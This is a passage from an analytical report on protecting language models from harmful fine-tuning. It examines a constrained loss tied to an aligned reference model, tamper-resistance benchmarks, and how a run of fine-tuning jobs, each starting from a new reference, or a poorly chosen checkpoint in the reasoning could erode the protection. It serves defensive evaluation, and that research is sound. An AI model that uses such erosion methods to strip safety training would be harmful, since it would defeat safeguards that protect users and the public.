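The best evidence on how protection holds up under longer training comes from other defences. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) applied six defences to four open-weight models and continued harmful training for three passes over the data at three learning rates. In all 72 runs on defended models, the model became more harmful, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT judge's 0-to-1 scale. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

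One exception was Zephyr-7B with the VAA defence, where the harmfulness score never exceeded 0.069. That model also started with much lower general ability than the undefended Zephyr (0.425 compared with 0.664), and the researchers can't say what would happen after more than three passes.

These defences all act before release, so the study doesn't include the constrained loss. Unlike them, the constrained loss acts at every training step, and the provider applying it can also limit how long a job runs. Someone who holds the weights can train for as long as they can afford. The provider's limit may matter as much as the loss, particularly for small files that need few steps.

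Repeated fine-tuning can also weaken the protection. According to OpenAI's guide, a customer can start a new job from a previously fine-tuned model. If the provider uses that model as the new reference, every ratio returns to 1 and every gradient weight returns to full strength. The model can then drift a little further from the original in each run, even if each run stays close to its own starting point.

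The earlier simplified estimate shows how much this could matter. Suppose the probability of a compliant first word rises from 0.001 to 0.5, growing by the same factor in each run. The table gives the total number of steps as a multiple of the number cross-entropy needs.

| Runs, with a new reference each time | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 41 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 8 |
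| 5 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

These figures ignore the effect of other positions and examples, but the remedy doesn't depend on the figures. The provider should keep the original aligned model as the reference for every later job. This requires one forward pass of that model over each new file, as in a first job. The ratio then measures all the change since the original model, so the constraint carries over from one job to the next.

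Qi and colleagues, An and colleagues, and *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* each measured the loss after a single round of fine-tuning, so their results don't show how either choice of reference performs over several rounds.

### Models that reason before answering

If the training examples include reasoning, the strong constraint applies to the first five tokens of that reasoning, which may not indicate whether the model will comply.

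The provider could restart the position count where the answer begins, but the protection may then come too late. During training, the frozen aligned model receives the same reasoning as the model being trained. If that reasoning already includes a decision to help, the aligned model may assign a high probability to a compliant answer. Suppose it gives the first compliant word a probability of 0.6. The ratio of the trained model's probability to the aligned model's can then never exceed 1.7. Even at β = 2, the gradient weight stays above 0.5, so the constraint would hardly slow learning.

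A better target would be the point in the reasoning that determines whether the model complies. Its position varies, so the provider would need a way to find it in each example. Protecting the whole reasoning instead could block the customer's task, since the customer may want to teach the model to reason better.

Published tests of the loss cover only models that answer directly, so its effect on reasoning models is untested. OpenAI's service offered supervised fine-tuning for GPT-4.1 models, which answer directly, but only reinforcement fine-tuning for reasoning models. Its reasoning models therefore had a second problem, because reinforcement fine-tuning has no example answers and instead rewards the reasoning behind highly graded answers.

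### What a convincing test would require

Neither TamperBench nor the study by Zloczower and colleagues tests the constrained loss, but their methods would test it better than a single run with fixed settings.

TamperBench uses nine kinds of tampering, two of which are harmless fine-tuning. For each model and each kind, it tries 40 combinations of training settings. It excludes results where the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by more than 10% of its original value, then reports the most harmful of the rest. All 21 models in the main comparison reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering.

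The utility limit matters because training can make a model willing to answer but unable to give useful help. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Counting such a model as a successful attack would make a defence look weaker than it is.

The choice of settings can also make a defence look much stronger than it is. A tuned version of the defence Booster lowered the StrongREJECT score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attack, but every defended model in the same comparison still scored at least 0.82 against the full-strength attack.

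Zloczower and colleagues also took measurements over time, saving 21 checkpoints in each run and training an undefended model in the same way for comparison. This shows whether a defence prevents harm or only delays it. But they ran each setting only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

A test of the constrained loss would have to adapt these methods to a fine-tuning service, where customers can't alter the model's internal activations or replace the loss. Attacks that require either don't apply. The test should instead cover the data customers could upload and every setting the service lets them change.

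| Part of the test | Why it matters for the constrained loss |
|---|---|
| Several kinds of harmful data, some made with knowledge of the schedule | Protection depends heavily on where the harm appears |
| A search over learning rates, with both the standard and the constrained loss | The first steps are almost unconstrained, so large ones can do lasting damage |
| Checkpoints well beyond the usual length of a run | The gradient weight delays learning without stopping it |
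| A limit on the loss of general ability | A damaged model can appear more harmful than it is |
| Task accuracy on harmless data, with the same β_t | A schedule that blocks the customer's task is of no use to a provider |
| Several sets of test requests and repeated runs | One set of requests or one run can mislead |

More than one safety benchmark is necessary because their results don't always agree. Across the TamperBench runs, increases in the StrongREJECT score correlated at only 0.54 to 0.71 with increases on three other safety benchmarks. The provider should also choose β_t and the warm-up using harmful data different from the final test's, and fix both before that test.

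Such a test would be large but feasible. Five kinds of data, 40 combinations of settings and two losses make 400 runs for each model. The provider could start with short runs, then continue only the most harmful ones to see how long the protection lasts. The most important figure is the worst result a customer could obtain with the settings the service allows, since a malicious customer needs only one successful run.
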